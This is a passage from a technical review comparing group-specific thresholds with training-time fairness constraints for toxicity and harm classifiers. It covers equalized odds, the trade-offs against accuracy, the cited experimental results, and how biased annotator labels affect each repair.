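The usual practice is to send reviewers the posts with the least certain scores, which helps some groups much more than others. When Surana tested a model with standard training, sending the least certain 20% of comments to review reduced the error gap on the remaining comments from 9.3 points to 0.8 for those mentioning Muslims, but only from 19.9 points to 13.5 for those mentioning white people.

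Noriega-Campero and colleagues suggest collecting more information about the people hardest to classify. In a test that predicted poverty from a survey of about 70,000 Mexican households, collecting different amounts of information from different groups equalised both error rates without random decisions. A toxicity filter could similarly look up earlier messages in the conversation when a post is ambiguous, though that context might not help enough.

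### The linear programme

Most teams don't need the rates to match exactly. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* shows how to find the best thresholds when the groups' rates may differ by up to r. The method treats this as a linear programme, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly.

The variables are each group's false positive rate F and detection rate D. If group s has h harmless posts and m harmful ones, and the team assigns a cost to each kind of error, the objective is

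$$\min\ \sum_s\Big(\text{cost of a wrongful flag}\times h_s F_s+\text{cost of a miss}\times m_s(1-D_s)\Big).$$

For every pair of groups a and b, the solution must satisfy

$$|F_a-F_b|\le r\quad\text{and}\quad|D_a-D_b|\le r.$$

Each group's pair of rates must also be achievable, which means the point lies on or under the group's curve after straight lines replace any dents in it. With two groups, there are only four variables. Once the software finds the best rates, it converts them back into thresholds. A corner of a group's achievable region gives one threshold, a point on an edge gives a random choice between two thresholds, and a point inside gives decisions that sometimes ignore the score.

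When r is 0, every group has to be at the same point, and usually only the lowest curve passes through it. A small r often removes the randomness because the curves tend to be close together where filters operate, so each group can stay on its own curve and still be within r of the others. In the example, A at 80% and 5% and B at 76% and 6% satisfy a limit of r = 0.05 with no coin flips. Moving from there to exact equality would add nine wrongful flags and four misses for A. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* also illustrates the method with a case where r = 0.05 makes random decisions unnecessary.

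If the curves are further apart than r, some randomness may remain. The best solution may also fall between two neighbouring thresholds. The team can use one of the two with little effect if the filter gives thousands of different scores, but the gap between them matters a lot if there are only a few possible scores, because hundreds of posts may be tied.

Nachum and Jiang found, in both invented examples and real data, that a group's threshold can move in one direction and then reverse as the permitted gap, r, grows. In one example, where the aim is equal shares of positive decisions, a group's best threshold is 0.25 when no gap is allowed, slightly lower when a small gap is allowed, and 0.75 when a large gap is allowed. A post that scores 0.5 would be flagged with no gap or a small one but not with a large one, while a post just under 0.25 would go from unflagged to flagged and back again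 as the gap grows. This makes it harder to explain to users how the fairness rule affected their posts.

Jang, Shi and Wang (2021), in *Group-Aware Threshold Adaptation for Fair Classification*, avoid random decisions. They fit a smooth curve to the distribution of scores in each group, separately for positive and negative cases. They then look for one fixed threshold per group that minimises the squared error rate plus λ times the squared gaps. This needs at most one pass through the data, so trying another λ takes little computation, unlike changing a penalty in training. The result usually falls short of exact equalized odds. They prove that if the detection rates are equal, the remaining gap in false positive rates has an upper limit that shrinks as the two groups' score distributions become more alike.

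### Changing the scores instead

Subtracting 0.15 from all of B's scores and keeping the threshold at 0.5 would have the same effect as raising B's threshold to 0.65. More generally, adjusting each group's scores without changing their order within the group, then applying a single threshold to everyone, is equivalent to setting a separate threshold for each group.

Recalibration is one such adjustment. The team checks how often posts with each score are harmful in each group, then changes the scores to match. The adjustment has to differ between groups. Surana tried a common method that rescales all scores with one number, but the best number was 1, which changes nothing. The model was already well calibrated on average, so a single number couldn't correct the errors in particular groups.

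Calibrating scores within each group doesn't equalize error rates when base rates differ. Canetti and colleagues show that a single threshold on these calibrated scores can also leave precision unequal, because the scores above the threshold may be distributed differently in each group. A team therefore has to choose between calibrated scores and equal error rates. Recalibration is the natural choice when moderators see the scores, since a score of 0.8 should mean the same thing whichever group a post belongs to.

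*A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (Xian and Zhao, 2024) reviews alternatives, including methods that change the scores only as much as needed to meet a fairness criterion. Xian and Zhao's own method returns decisions rather than scores, and they warn that moving its threshold later can undo the fairness correction. Likewise, the 0.15 adjustment narrows the gap at a threshold of 0.5 but may not at 0.3. A website that makes its filter stricter during an election would have to refit its group thresholds.

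### Several groups and few examples

Exact equalized odds reduces accuracy more as groups are added, because all groups must share the same true and false positive rates, and that point has to lie on or under every group's ROC curve, including the lowest. One group that the filter handles badly can worsen the results for all the others.

Groups also overlap. A post may mention both Muslims and women, and separate thresholds for the two groups could lead to conflicting decisions. Surana assigned each comment to the first identity it mentioned, which is simple but ignores the overlap. Xian and Zhao's method adds together the corrections for each group. In a simple version, if mentioning Muslims raises the threshold by 0.10 and mentioning women raises it by 0.05, the threshold for a post that mentions both would rise from 0.5 to 0.65. The same method can use estimated probabilities of membership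 when a post's group is unknown.

Adding the corrections for Muslims and for women can equalise the rates for each of those groups without equalising them for Muslim women. The alternative is to treat every combination of attributes as its own group, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024 combinations, and most would have very few labelled posts.

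Small samples make measured rates uncertain, even with two groups. B's detection rate of 76% comes from 100 harmful posts, so its margin of error is about 8 points either way. The 4-point gap between A and B could easily be due to chance. B's false positive rate is more precise, with a margin of 1.6 points, because it comes from 900 harmless posts. In Surana's test set of 20,000 comments, four of the eight identity groups had fewer than 50 toxic comments each. A measured detection rate of 80% for one of those groups would have a margin of at least 11 points.

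Requiring a tiny gap between groups in a small sample mostly fits the thresholds to chance variation. Xian and Zhao found that the smallest permitted gaps didn't always hold on new data, and that accuracy fell faster as the limit got tighter. Their theoretical guarantee weakens quickly for small groups. Halving a group's share of the posts weakens it as much as cutting the total number of posts to a quarter.

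*Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) is a useful warning about small groups, although it concerns software that predicts which students will drop out. The researchers applied six corrections to a model's outputs, using 168,550 student records from a Canadian college. The corrections moved errors between groups without consistently reducing the disparities, and small, marginalised groups remained poorly served. Two of the six helped groups that were already advantaged, because the researchers' versions of these methods classified groups as disadvantaged based on their size.

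### The order within a group

A threshold doesn't change the order of the posts within a group. If one of group B's posts scores higher than another, no threshold will flag only the lower-scoring one.

Surana's results show that thresholds can achieve little when a model's scores order a group's comments poorly. For each identity group, Surana chose the threshold that brought its error rate closest to the rate for comments mentioning no group, then tested it on new comments. The gap fell only from 19.9 points to 19.7 for comments mentioning white people, and rose from 9.3 to 11.2 for those mentioning Muslims. Surana attributes this to harmless comments with extremely high scores, but that doesn't fit the model with standard training very well, since it rarely gave harmless comments such high scores. For comments mentioning white people, the low subgroup AUC seems a better explanation, and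 the small samples probably contributed.

The test is also harder to meet than equal false positive rates. Raising a group's threshold can bring its false positive rate down to a chosen level, though the classifier then misses more harm. But a group's total error rate has a minimum, and if that minimum is above the other group's error rate, no threshold for the first group can close the gap.

Training-time constraints can improve or worsen how a model ranks the members of a group. In *Reranking individuals*, Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024) prove that changing this ranking makes sense only when the biased scores get it wrong, and that group thresholds are enough when the scores rank each group correctly. In their example, a model uses education to predict high income but gives women 90% of the score of equally educated men. Multiplying the women's threshold by 0.9 removes the bias completely,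 because the model still ranks the women correctly among themselves.

The proof assumes that biased data is the only source of error in the scores. Real filters also make errors unrelated to bias, so a better model could improve the ranking even where there is no bias within a group. Hardt and colleagues recommend adjusting thresholds only when better data and better inputs are no longer an option.

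## Which repair does better if the labels are correct?

On tabular data, group thresholds matched or beat every training-time constraint in a comparison of 11,000 models. They also look somewhat better on toxicity data, but the direct comparisons are so small that one or two comments can decide a result. Theory suggests that thresholds do about as well as any repair can when a filter's scores are close to the true probabilities of harm, but that they can fail completely when the scores are poor.

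### Why thresholds can be the best repair

Hardt and colleagues proved that no repair that achieves equalized odds does better than group thresholds if the filter's scores are ideal. An ideal score is the true probability that a post is harmful, given everything the filter can see, including the post's group.

For any filter that meets equalized odds, the proof constructs a simpler one that uses only each post's ideal score and group. When a post from group B has a score of 0.7, the simpler filter picks a random post from group B with the same score and copies the original filter's decision on it. Exactly 70% of the group B posts with this score are harmful, and nothing else in their text helps to tell which ones, because the ideal score already accounts for all of the text. Copying therefore leaves group B's false positive rate and detection rate unchanged. So a rule that uses only the score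 and the group can match the error rates of any filter that meets equalized odds. The best such rule sets a threshold for each group, with random decisions where exact equality requires them.

Real scores are never ideal, so Hardt and colleagues also proved a limit on how much thresholds can lose:

$$\text{error rate with thresholds}\le\text{lowest error rate of any fair filter}+2\sqrt{2}\,d.$$

At the same threshold, the real and ideal scores may give a group different false positive rates or different detection rates. The largest such difference, across all groups and thresholds, is d.

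This guarantee is too loose to be useful for most harm filters. If d is 3 percentage points, thresholds could raise the error rate by as much as 8.5 points. But only about 8% of the comments in Borkan and colleagues' dataset are toxic, so a filter that flags nothing is wrong 8% of the time and meets equalized odds exactly. To guarantee no more than one extra error per 100 posts, d would have to be about a third of a point. The proofs also assume that every post's group is available to the filter, that the team knows the exact error rates instead of estimating them from a sample, and that random decisions are acceptable.

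Xian and Zhao give a similar limit based on individual scores. With two classes and the group known, the extra error is at most twice the average distance between the model's scores and the true probabilities. Inaccurate scores do more damage when the permitted gap is small. They also cite Globus-Harris and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that corrections after training match training-time methods if the scores are "multicalibrated", which roughly means that they match frequencies within many overlapping sets of texts and not just on average. The toxicity classifier that Surana trained in the standard way falls well short of this, since its scores were less reliable for all eight identity groups than for other comments.

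### When thresholds fail

*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) constructs a case in which correcting a model after training is no better than guessing. In a harm-filter version with illustrative numbers, half of all posts are harmful. Group 1 wrote 95% of the harmful posts and 5% of the harmless ones, and group 0 wrote the rest. In both groups, a warning word appears in 90% of harmful posts and 10% of harmless ones.

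A model trained only to minimize errors will rely on the author's group, which makes it wrong 5% of the time, rather than on the word, which would make it wrong 10% of the time. It flags everything from group 1 and nothing from group 0, so its decisions contain no information except the group. Any correction that meets equalized odds has to ignore those decisions, and the corrected filter is wrong half the time. A filter that used only the word would have met equalized odds with its 10% error rate.

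The correction fails because the model returned a yes or no and threw away everything else it could have learned. A model that returned true probabilities would have given these scores:

| | Word present | Word absent |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| Group 0 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

A threshold of 0.8 for group 1 and 0.2 for group 0 flags exactly the posts that contain the word, which is the best fair filter available. Harm classifiers usually minimise a logarithmic loss, which rewards accurate probabilities, so this case is not a serious objection to setting thresholds on their scores. It matters more for moderation services that return only a verdict, because the verdicts may lack the information a team needs to correct the disparity.

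Woodworth and colleagues also give a version for scores, in which the model can use only one of its two inputs. Without a fairness constraint, it uses the group, which is slightly more informative than the word, and group-specific thresholds again do no better than chance. With a fairness constraint in training, it would have used the word instead. Real text filters have far more than two inputs, but a small model trained on little data could have a milder form of this problem if it learns identity words and not much else.

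Woodworth and colleagues conclude that fairness has to enter the training itself, but they don't recommend relying on the constraint alone. They propose a two-step procedure that trains with an approximate constraint on half of the data and uses the other half to correct the remaining gap. They show that this makes better use of limited data than minimising training error under a constraint. They also prove that finding the best constrained yes-or-no classifier is computationally hard in general, so practical training-time methods have to approximate it.

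### A test on 11,000 models

These counterexamples show what can happen, but not how often. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* covers five prediction tasks from a US census survey, each with records on 0.6 to 2.3 million people, and a medical survey with about 49,000 records. The tasks include predicting income, commuting time and whether someone has moved house, and the groups are racial. One of the two researchers co-wrote the 2016 paper by Hardt and colleagues, so he had a stake in the result, but the code and detailed results are public.

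For each task, they trained 1,000 models, using 50 random settings for each of 20 combinations of model type and fairness method. The fairness methods included both versions of Agarwal and colleagues' reductions, a constrained form of gradient boosting (a method that combines many small decision trees), and two methods that alter the data before training.

The study was designed to avoid two mistakes in earlier comparisons. Researchers had often used thresholds to make error rates exactly equal across groups while allowing other methods to leave a gap, which made thresholds look worse. They had also compared repairs on different underlying models, so a repair could look better only because its model was better.

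"Unprocessing" accounts for differences between the underlying models by giving the constrained model the group thresholds that make it most accurate, regardless of fairness. For example, a standard model might be 82% accurate with a gap of 20 points, and a constrained model 80% accurate with a gap of 5 points, so neither is clearly better. If the new thresholds raise the constrained model's accuracy only to 81%, its scores are slightly worse than the standard model's, and the standard model with suitable thresholds should be more accurate at a gap of 5 points.

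The researchers unprocessed all 1,000 models for each task and picked the most accurate one on validation data. They then set group thresholds on that model for every permitted gap and compared the results with all the other models on new data. At every gap and on every dataset, the model with group thresholds matched or beat the others, within the margin of error. The result also held when they included only white and Black people, though two of the five census tasks were easy tests in that comparison because the most accurate model had a gap below 1 point before any repair.

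Thresholds also took less computation. The main reductions method took at least ten times as long to train as ordinary gradient boosting, while finding the thresholds usually took a few seconds once the scores were available. The constrained models varied widely in how large a gap they left between groups, and thresholds gave much finer control over its size.

On three of the five census tasks, however, the most accurate model came from a fairness method rather than standard training. The method was a training-time constraint for moving house, and for commuting time and employment it was one that removes correlations between race and the other inputs before training (although one caption in the paper credits a training-time constraint for employment too). The researchers suspect that some fairness methods gain from using more computing power, and they cite work suggesting that constraints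 can help a model generalise. The best result for moving house therefore combined both repairs, a constraint in training and thresholds afterwards, much as Woodworth and colleagues had proposed. In practice, this supports using whichever training method gives the most accurate scores and then setting the thresholds.

The study includes no text, and there is a specific reason to doubt that the result carries over to toxicity. The researchers think that thresholds did well because gradient boosting produces nearly ideal scores on tables of this kind. Unprocessing hardly changed the standard models, which is what one would expect if their scores were calibrated within each group. With such scores, the most accurate threshold is the same for every group:

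$$\text{threshold}=\frac{\text{cost of a wrongful flag}}{\text{cost of a wrongful flag}+\text{cost of a miss}}.$$

If a miss is four times as bad as a wrongful flag, for example, the threshold is 0.2 for every group. Toxicity scores can be much less reliable for some groups than for others, as Surana's were. Even among the tabular datasets, the results were least certain for the medical survey, which had the fewest records.

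### Corrections on toxicity models

Baldini and colleagues tested corrections applied after training to 14 language models with 12 million to 400 million parameters. They used a version of Borkan and colleagues' comments and the HateXplain posts. To measure unfairness, they compared texts that mention a topic with texts that don't, and took the larger of the gap in false positive rates and the gap in detection rates.

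Their main method adjusts the scores to narrow the gap and then applies a single threshold, so it is similar to using group thresholds. For BERT, it cut the gap for comments that mention religion from 18 points to 8, and the gap for comments that mention gender or sexual orientation from 10 points to 5. The gap for race fell only from 10 points to 9. Halving the gap for religion reduced accuracy by about 2%. The original method of Hardt and colleagues was also effective at closing gaps, but it reduced accuracy somewhat and offers only one combination of fairness and accuracy.

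The gap for comments about LGBT people stayed at 15 points. Baldini and colleagues had fitted the correction to all comments that mention gender or sexual orientation, most of which are about men or women. A correction fitted to such a broad category won't necessarily help a small group within it. The same approach worked better for religion, where the gap fell from 20 points to 11 for Muslims and from 10 to 3 for Christians, but it left the gap for Jewish people at 6.

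When Baldini and colleagues trained the same model several times and changed only the random seed (which sets the starting values of the final layers and the order of the examples), accuracy hardly changed, but the fairness gap varied by up to 5 points on the comments and often by 15 or more on HateXplain. One large model's gap for posts that mention religion ranged from 11 to 30 points, while its balanced accuracy stayed between 79% and 80%. This variation affects every comparison of the two repairs. Their results can't settle which repair is better, because they didn't test any training-time constraint.

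Variation between training runs makes training-time constraints harder to evaluate than group-specific thresholds. Setting thresholds doesn't change the model, so a team can compare the gap before and after on the same scores. Adding a constraint requires a new training run, so the team needs repeated runs to tell whether a 4-point drop in the gap came from the constraint or from the random seed.

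Adding training data also helped on the comments, where Baldini and colleagues found that the gap generally kept shrinking even after accuracy had levelled off. They saw no such pattern on HateXplain, a far smaller dataset.

### A direct comparison on toxicity data

*OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024) presents a software toolkit that searches for the best combination of group thresholds, and compares group thresholds with two training-time penalties on BERT. One penalty aims for equal detection rates and the other for equal shares of flagged texts. The paper groups Polish tweets by the author's gender, and English comments by the religion or race they mention. Each cell below gives the balanced accuracy, then the gap in detection rates in percentage points.

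| | Polish tweets, gender | Comments, religion | Comments, race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 63.2%, 21.4 | 74.8%, 7.3 | 68.9%, 23.7 |
| Penalty for unequal detection | 59.6%, 13.2 | 68.8%, 4.6 | 64.5%, 5.9 |
| Penalty for unequal flagged shares | 61.7%, 17.9 | 69.2%, 3.7 | 64.6%, 4.4 |
| Group thresholds | 71.2%, 7.3 | 74.2%, 4.8 | 68.5%, 0.4 |

Group-specific thresholds look clearly better. They kept or improved balanced accuracy, while both penalties lowered it, and they left the smallest gap between groups in two of the three tests. They did this even though the filter relied on a second classifier to predict each text's group.

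Part of this advantage probably has nothing to do with fairness. The thresholds in the table were chosen to give the highest balanced accuracy on validation data while keeping the gap under 5 points. The penalised models appear to have kept their default threshold, which is a poor choice for balanced accuracy when harmful texts are rare. When Delaney and colleagues chose thresholds for a different measure of accuracy, the results for religion were almost identical to those of the flagged-shares penalty, with a gap of 3.8 points versus 3.7 and a balanced accuracy of 69.5% versus 69.2%.

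The test sets also contain very few harmful examples for some groups. The test set for race has only 25 toxic comments about Asian people, so each one changes the detection rate for that group by 4 points. The difference between a gap of 5.9 points and one of 0.4 is therefore little more than one comment. The Polish test set has only 29 hateful tweets for one of the two genders, and the difference between the thresholds and the better penalty is fewer than two of those tweets.

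Another result suggests that chance played a large part. When the researchers gave the filter the true groups instead of its guesses, the gap for race rose from 0.4 points to 20.5. Better information about groups shouldn't make thresholds so much worse. Delaney and colleagues conclude that the shortage of toxic examples was a bigger limitation than the guessing, which seems right. Their method's best setting reduced the gap more than any other method did on each dataset, but some of its settings did worse than a penalty, so the advantage was not as consistent as they claim. None of these tests measured differences in false positive rates, so they don't show whether some groups have harmless posts removed more often.

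Their results on photographs are stronger. On 14 tasks such as detecting glasses or a smile, thresholds cut the gap in detection rates between men and women from 16.5 points to 3.2, while accuracy fell only from 93.1% to 92.8%. The best training-time method they ran themselves left a gap of 7.8 points at 92.6% accuracy. Thresholds can do well on data far more complex than census tables, but the researchers point out that gender is probably easier to infer from a face than from a short text.

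### Constraints on memorised examples

Large networks can memorise their training examples, which can make a fairness constraint useless. If a model classifies every training text correctly, the false positive rate is 0% and the detection rate is 100% in every group, so any fairness constraint on those rates is already satisfied. In the reductions method, the multipliers then shrink towards zero and the program trains an ordinary classifier. A penalty on scores also vanishes once harmless training texts in every group score close to 0. The model still makes mistakes on new texts, and its error rates on those texts still differ between groups.

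Delaney and colleagues show this with models that fitted their training data perfectly. The reductions method showed no gap in training in any of the three cases. The gap below is again the difference in detection rates on new data, in percentage points.

| | Training-time constraint: accuracy, gap | Group thresholds: accuracy, gap |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, census data | 81%, 8.8 | 81%, 1.1 |
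| Random forest, census data | 86%, 7.5 | 86%, 3.3 |
| Gradient boosting, medical data | 89%, 11.8 | 87%, 2.9 |

The thresholds held up because the team chose them on validation data that the model hadn't seen, where its mistakes were visible.

A team can avoid much of this problem by tuning its models carefully. The models in the table used default settings, and Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that careful tuning can keep errors similar on old and new data. Sagawa and colleagues made Group DRO work by stopping training early. The number of passes through the training data probably matters a lot for text filters too. Delaney and colleagues trained BERT for ten passes, while Baldini and colleagues used one to three and Surana used two. Ten passes may have weakened the penalties that Delaney and colleagues compared with their thresholds.

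Thresholds can overfit too, although a team normally fits only one number per group. Delaney and colleagues also tested a version with several thresholds per group on census data, without using anyone's sex to make decisions. Its clear advantage on the validation data disappeared on new data.

### Retraining, thresholds and human review on one model

Surana's study comes closest to directly comparing the two repairs for toxicity classifiers in realistic use, because it covers ranking, calibration, thresholds and human review with the same small model, DistilBERT. It compares standard training with reweighting and Group DRO, neither of which is strictly a fairness constraint.

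Reweighting and Group DRO both made the classifier less likely to flag harmless comments that mention identity groups, but more likely to miss harmful ones. With reweighting, BPSN AUC rose from 0.80 to 0.92 for comments that mention gay and lesbian people, from 0.82 to 0.91 for those that mention Muslims, and from 0.76 to 0.82 for those that mention Black people. Group DRO gave smaller gains for every group except Black people, for whom BPSN AUC reached 0.84. BNSP AUC for comments that mention Christians fell from 0.95 to 0.83 with reweighting and to 0.90 with Group DRO. Overall AUC fell from 0.940 to 0.926 with reweighting and to 0.928 with Group DRO.

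Neither method improved the ranking within a group, so the retraining mostly shifted groups' scores relative to other comments. Group thresholds can do that too, so a team could probably get much the same effect without retraining.

Retraining made the scores less reliable, a side effect that thresholds don't have. With standard training, the calibration error was 0.010 for comments that mention no identity group, 0.087 for those that mention white people, and 0.095 for those that mention Black people. Reweighting raised the last two to about 0.26. Group DRO removed the differences between groups, but only by making the scores unreliable for everyone, and the error for comments that mention no group rose to 0.118.

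Both methods gave some harmless comments scores above 0.99. These made up 1.5% to 4.3% of the harmless comments about white people, Muslims, and gay and lesbian people, which is only a few comments in each group, but standard training produced none. Reweighting lowered the average score of harmless comments that mention white people from 0.21 to 0.13, so most of their writers benefited, but a few fared much worse. One harmless comment, about how often the police shoot white and Black people, went from 0.68 to 0.99. A threshold high enough to spare that comment would let through nearly all real abuse, so a team that plans to use thresholds has reason to be wary of training methods that produce such scores.

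The table compares the small effect of group thresholds, which Surana tested only on the standard model, with the effect of retraining. It shows how many percentage points higher the total error rate was for comments that mention each group than for comments that mention none.

| Comments that mention | Standard training | With group thresholds | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White people | 19.9 | 19.7 | 21.7 | 20.5 |
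| Muslims | 9.3 | 11.2 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Christians | 3.8 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Women | 3.6 | 4.7 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Men | 5.1 | 4.7 | 5.9 | 5.9 |

Taken at face value, retraining did better than thresholds for Muslims and Christians, and worse for white people and men. But the thresholds were set to equalise total error rates. Thresholds that equalised false positive rates or detection rates might have worked much better, but the study didn't test them. The groups are also small. For Muslims, the results for thresholds and reweighting differ by about 11 comments out of 247. Surana's margins of error reflect the choice of test comments but not the random seed, which Baldini and colleagues found could change a gap by several points on similar data.

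The results for human review of uncertain cases (abstention) favour standard training more clearly. With standard training, review works well on average because the model's mistakes tend to have middling scores. If moderators reviewed the least certain half of the comments that mention no group, the error rate on the rest would be close to zero. Reweighting makes review less effective, and Group DRO makes it counterproductive, because the model's most confident predictions are no longer its most accurate.

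Moderator review helped much less with comments that mention white people. With all three training methods, the filter got at least 14% of its remaining decisions on these comments wrong, however many comments went to moderators. For comments that mention Muslims, the gap was small when moderators reviewed 20% of all comments but widened again to 3.7 points when they reviewed 30%, though the increase is probably noise.

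Surana considers reweighting the more defensible practical choice, which is reasonable if the alternative is Group DRO. But for a website that removes high-scoring posts automatically or relies on moderators for uncertain ones, standard training with group thresholds seems the better starting point if the model ranks each group's posts reasonably well. Without such a model, a team needs better data or a better model before either repair can help much.

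### Larger models

All these toxicity results come from models that are small by current standards. The largest that Baldini and colleagues tested had 400 million parameters, a twentieth the size of the 8-billion-parameter guardrail Qwen3Guard. Surana writes that larger models need testing too, but size alone may not make much difference to fairness. In Baldini and colleagues' experiments, larger models had slightly smaller gaps, but the correlation was weak (−0.36 on the comments and −0.19 on HateXplain).

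In theory, thresholds should be the better choice for larger models. These models have the capacity to learn more than identity words, so they are less likely to end up like Woodworth and colleagues' limited model. Xian and Zhao think that training large models makes nearly ideal scores achievable. A larger model can also memorise more of its training data, which weakens fairness constraints, and trying several penalty weights on it takes more compute.

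In Hindi, however, the larger version of Qwen3Guard that Sabadin and colleagues tested did no better than the small one. Thresholds can't repair the model's weakness in Hindi, and a fairness constraint might not either, since the model would still need to learn to recognize hate in that language.

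## What does each repair do if the labels are biased?

Both repairs rely on the recorded labels to measure the gap between groups and to check whether it has closed. If annotators make different mistakes about different groups, either repair can adjust the filter in the wrong direction or leave a real gap in place. In theory, neither is much more robust to these mistakes than the other. The result depends more on which posts the annotators mislabelled and which error rate the team equalises. Equalising the right rate can sometimes correct for even severe mislabelling.

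### Groups A and B again

In the earlier labelling example, groups A and B each have 1,000 posts, of which 100 are harmful, and annotators wrongly mark 90 of B's harmless posts as harmful. In Case 1, these mistakes are unrelated to the filter's scores. The filter treats the groups equally, but its measured detection rate is 80% for A and 44.5% for B.

A team that wants equal detection rates might lower B's threshold until the filter detects 95% of B's harmful posts and wrongly flags 30% of the harmless ones. The filter then catches 15 more harmful posts but flags 270 harmless ones, up from 45. The measured detection rate reaches only 64%, because the filter still leaves up 63 of the 90 harmless posts mislabelled as harmful, and each counts as a miss. To reach 80%, it would have to flag 152 of the 190 posts recorded as harmful. Even if it caught all 100 that really are harmful, it would also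 have to flag 52 of the 90 mislabelled posts, which means flagging about 58% of B's harmless posts.

The team could instead raise A's threshold until the filter catches only 44.5% of A's harmful posts. It would then miss about 55 of them instead of 20, even though A's labels are correct. Using software that minimises recorded errors may well lead to this result, since flagging hundreds more of B's posts adds more recorded errors than missing another 35 of A's harmful ones.

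A training-time penalty on detection rates pushes the classifier towards the same result. The penalty depends on the difference between the average score of A's 100 posts labelled harmful and that of B's 190. Training can shrink this difference by raising the scores of B's mislabelled posts, and of harmless posts like them, or by lowering the scores of A's harmful posts.

Equalising false positive rates would do no damage here, since the measured rates are 5% for both groups and so are the true ones.

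In Case 2 the filter has learned the annotators' mistake, and its measured rates are identical for the two groups, so neither repair would change anything. The filter would still flag 12.5% of B's harmless posts and 5% of A's. The most awkward case may be a filter that has partly learned the mistake and flags 36 of the 90 mislabelled posts. Its measured detection rate for B is 61%, so a team that equalises detection would lower B's threshold, even though the filter already flags too many of B's harmless posts.

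### Harm to the correctly labelled group

Wang and colleagues prove that a fairness constraint can make a classifier useless for the group with correct labels. They consider two identical groups. Annotators label the first correctly but mislabel the same share of harmful and harmless cases in the second. If the classifier must have equal detection rates across the groups on the recorded labels, its detection rate is no higher than its false positive rate, which is no better than guessing.

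The formula from Case 1 shows why. Suppose the classifier has the same true detection rate, D, and the same true false positive rate, F, in both groups. Its measured detection rate is D for the first group and (1 − a)D + aF for the second, where a is the share of the second group's "harmful" labels that are wrong. These rates are equal only if D = F. A classifier that uses each case's group can equalize the measured rates without meeting this condition, but only by treating identical groups differently.

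They found a similar effect when predicting income from census data. They flipped 30% of the women's labels at random and left the men's unchanged. They then trained one classifier in the standard way and another with Agarwal and colleagues' reductions method, set to equalise true positive rates. A "positive" here must mean someone who earns $50,000 or less, since the figures are inconsistent otherwise.

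| | Standard training | Equal true positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, women | 97.1% | 96.4% |
| True positive rate, men | 92.4% | 98.3% |
| False positive rate, women | 53.4% | 78.1% |
| False positive rate, men | 46.8% | 84.3% |
| Accuracy, women | 91.6% | 88.3% |
| Accuracy, men | 80.4% | 73.0% |

The constraint narrowed the gap in true positive rates from 4.7 points to 1.8, but mostly by making the classifier give nearly everyone the same answer. The rates in the table imply that about 89% of the women and 69% of the men are low earners. A program that classified everyone as a low earner would therefore be slightly more accurate than the constrained classifier for women, and only about 4 points less accurate for men.

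### Correcting the loss

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to adjust the training objective for the annotators' mistakes. Let e again be the share of a group's harmless posts that annotators mark as harmful, and m the share of its harmful posts that they mark as harmless. Write ℓ₁ for the loss a post's score would incur if the post were harmful, and ℓ₀ for the loss if it were harmless. The corrected losses are

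$$\text{recorded as harmful: }\frac{(1-e)\,\ell_1-m\,\ell_0}{1-e-m},\qquad \text{recorded as harmless: }\frac{(1-m)\,\ell_0-e\,\ell_1}{1-e-m}.$$

For group B, e is 10% and m is 0. The loss for posts recorded as harmful stays ℓ₁, and the loss for posts recorded as harmless becomes (ℓ₀ − 0.1ℓ₁)/0.9. Suppose all 900 of B's harmless posts get the same score. The 810 with correct labels contribute 900ℓ₀ − 90ℓ₁ to the total loss, and the 90 mislabelled ones contribute 90ℓ₁. The sum is 900ℓ₀, the same as with correct labels.

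This works only if the mistakes are spread evenly over the harmless posts. If all 90 mislabelled posts are in one dialect, training still raises the scores of posts in that dialect, and the compensation goes to the other 810 posts, which didn't need it.

The correction also requires e and m for each group. Wang and colleagues estimate them by training a first model on the recorded labels and counting the cases where its score strongly contradicts the label. That should find misclicks, but it won't find errors the model has learned to repeat from the annotators, because its scores for those posts agree with the labels. A second version of the method needs only the sum of e and m. It subtracts the loss the model would get if texts and labels were paired at random, so favouring the more common label gives the model no advantage.

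Wang and colleagues also correct the fairness constraint, using the formulas that recover Case 2's true rates from its measured ones. Those formulas assume that the filter's decisions depend on the true label only through the recorded one, which they justify on the grounds that the filter trains only on recorded labels. But the filter's decisions also depend on the text, which is evidence of harm whatever label an annotator recorded. When annotators' mistakes are random, the right assumption is Case 1's, that among posts with the same true label, the filter's decisions are unrelated to which posts were mislabeled. Applied to Case 1, the corrected constraint would estimate B's detection rate at 44.5% and its false positive rate at 8.9%, when the true rates are 80% and 5%.

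Wang and colleagues tested their method on randomly flipped labels, which fit Case 1's assumption better than their own, but the method still often worked. In six tests on heavily mislabelled tabular data, they compared it with applying an equalized-odds constraint to the uncorrected labels. When they supplied the true values of e and m, the corrected loss reduced the largest gap between groups in five of the six tests, for instance from 8.4 points to 1.5 on the census data. In the sixth, on credit records for 1,000 people, the gap rose from 2.7 points to 11.8.

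The correction can also make a classifier worse when few labels are wrong. With 10% of the women's labels flipped and the men's left alone, the gap was 5.2 points with the corrected loss and 3.9 without it. When Wang and colleagues added no mistakes to the census data, the correction lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 77.0% and widened the gap from 0.5 points to 3.5. A team that applies the correction without first checking its annotators' work could easily make a sound filter worse.

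### When a constraint undoes the mistakes

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They prove that a fairness constraint on biased labels can recover the classifier that is most accurate on the true labels. They have decisions such as hiring in mind, where a positive is a good candidate and biased assessors record some of one group's good candidates as bad. Requiring equal true positive rates on the recorded labels undoes the damage, even if the assessors got most of the good candidates wrong, under these conditions:

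- The mistakes affect one group, run in one direction, and hit that group's good candidates at random.
- Both groups have the same share of good candidates. The best possible classifier also selects the same share of each group and is equally accurate for both, with its errors spread at random.
- The mislabelled group isn't too large and the outcome isn't too hard to predict. If the group makes up a quarter of the data, the best classifier's error rate can be anything below a third.

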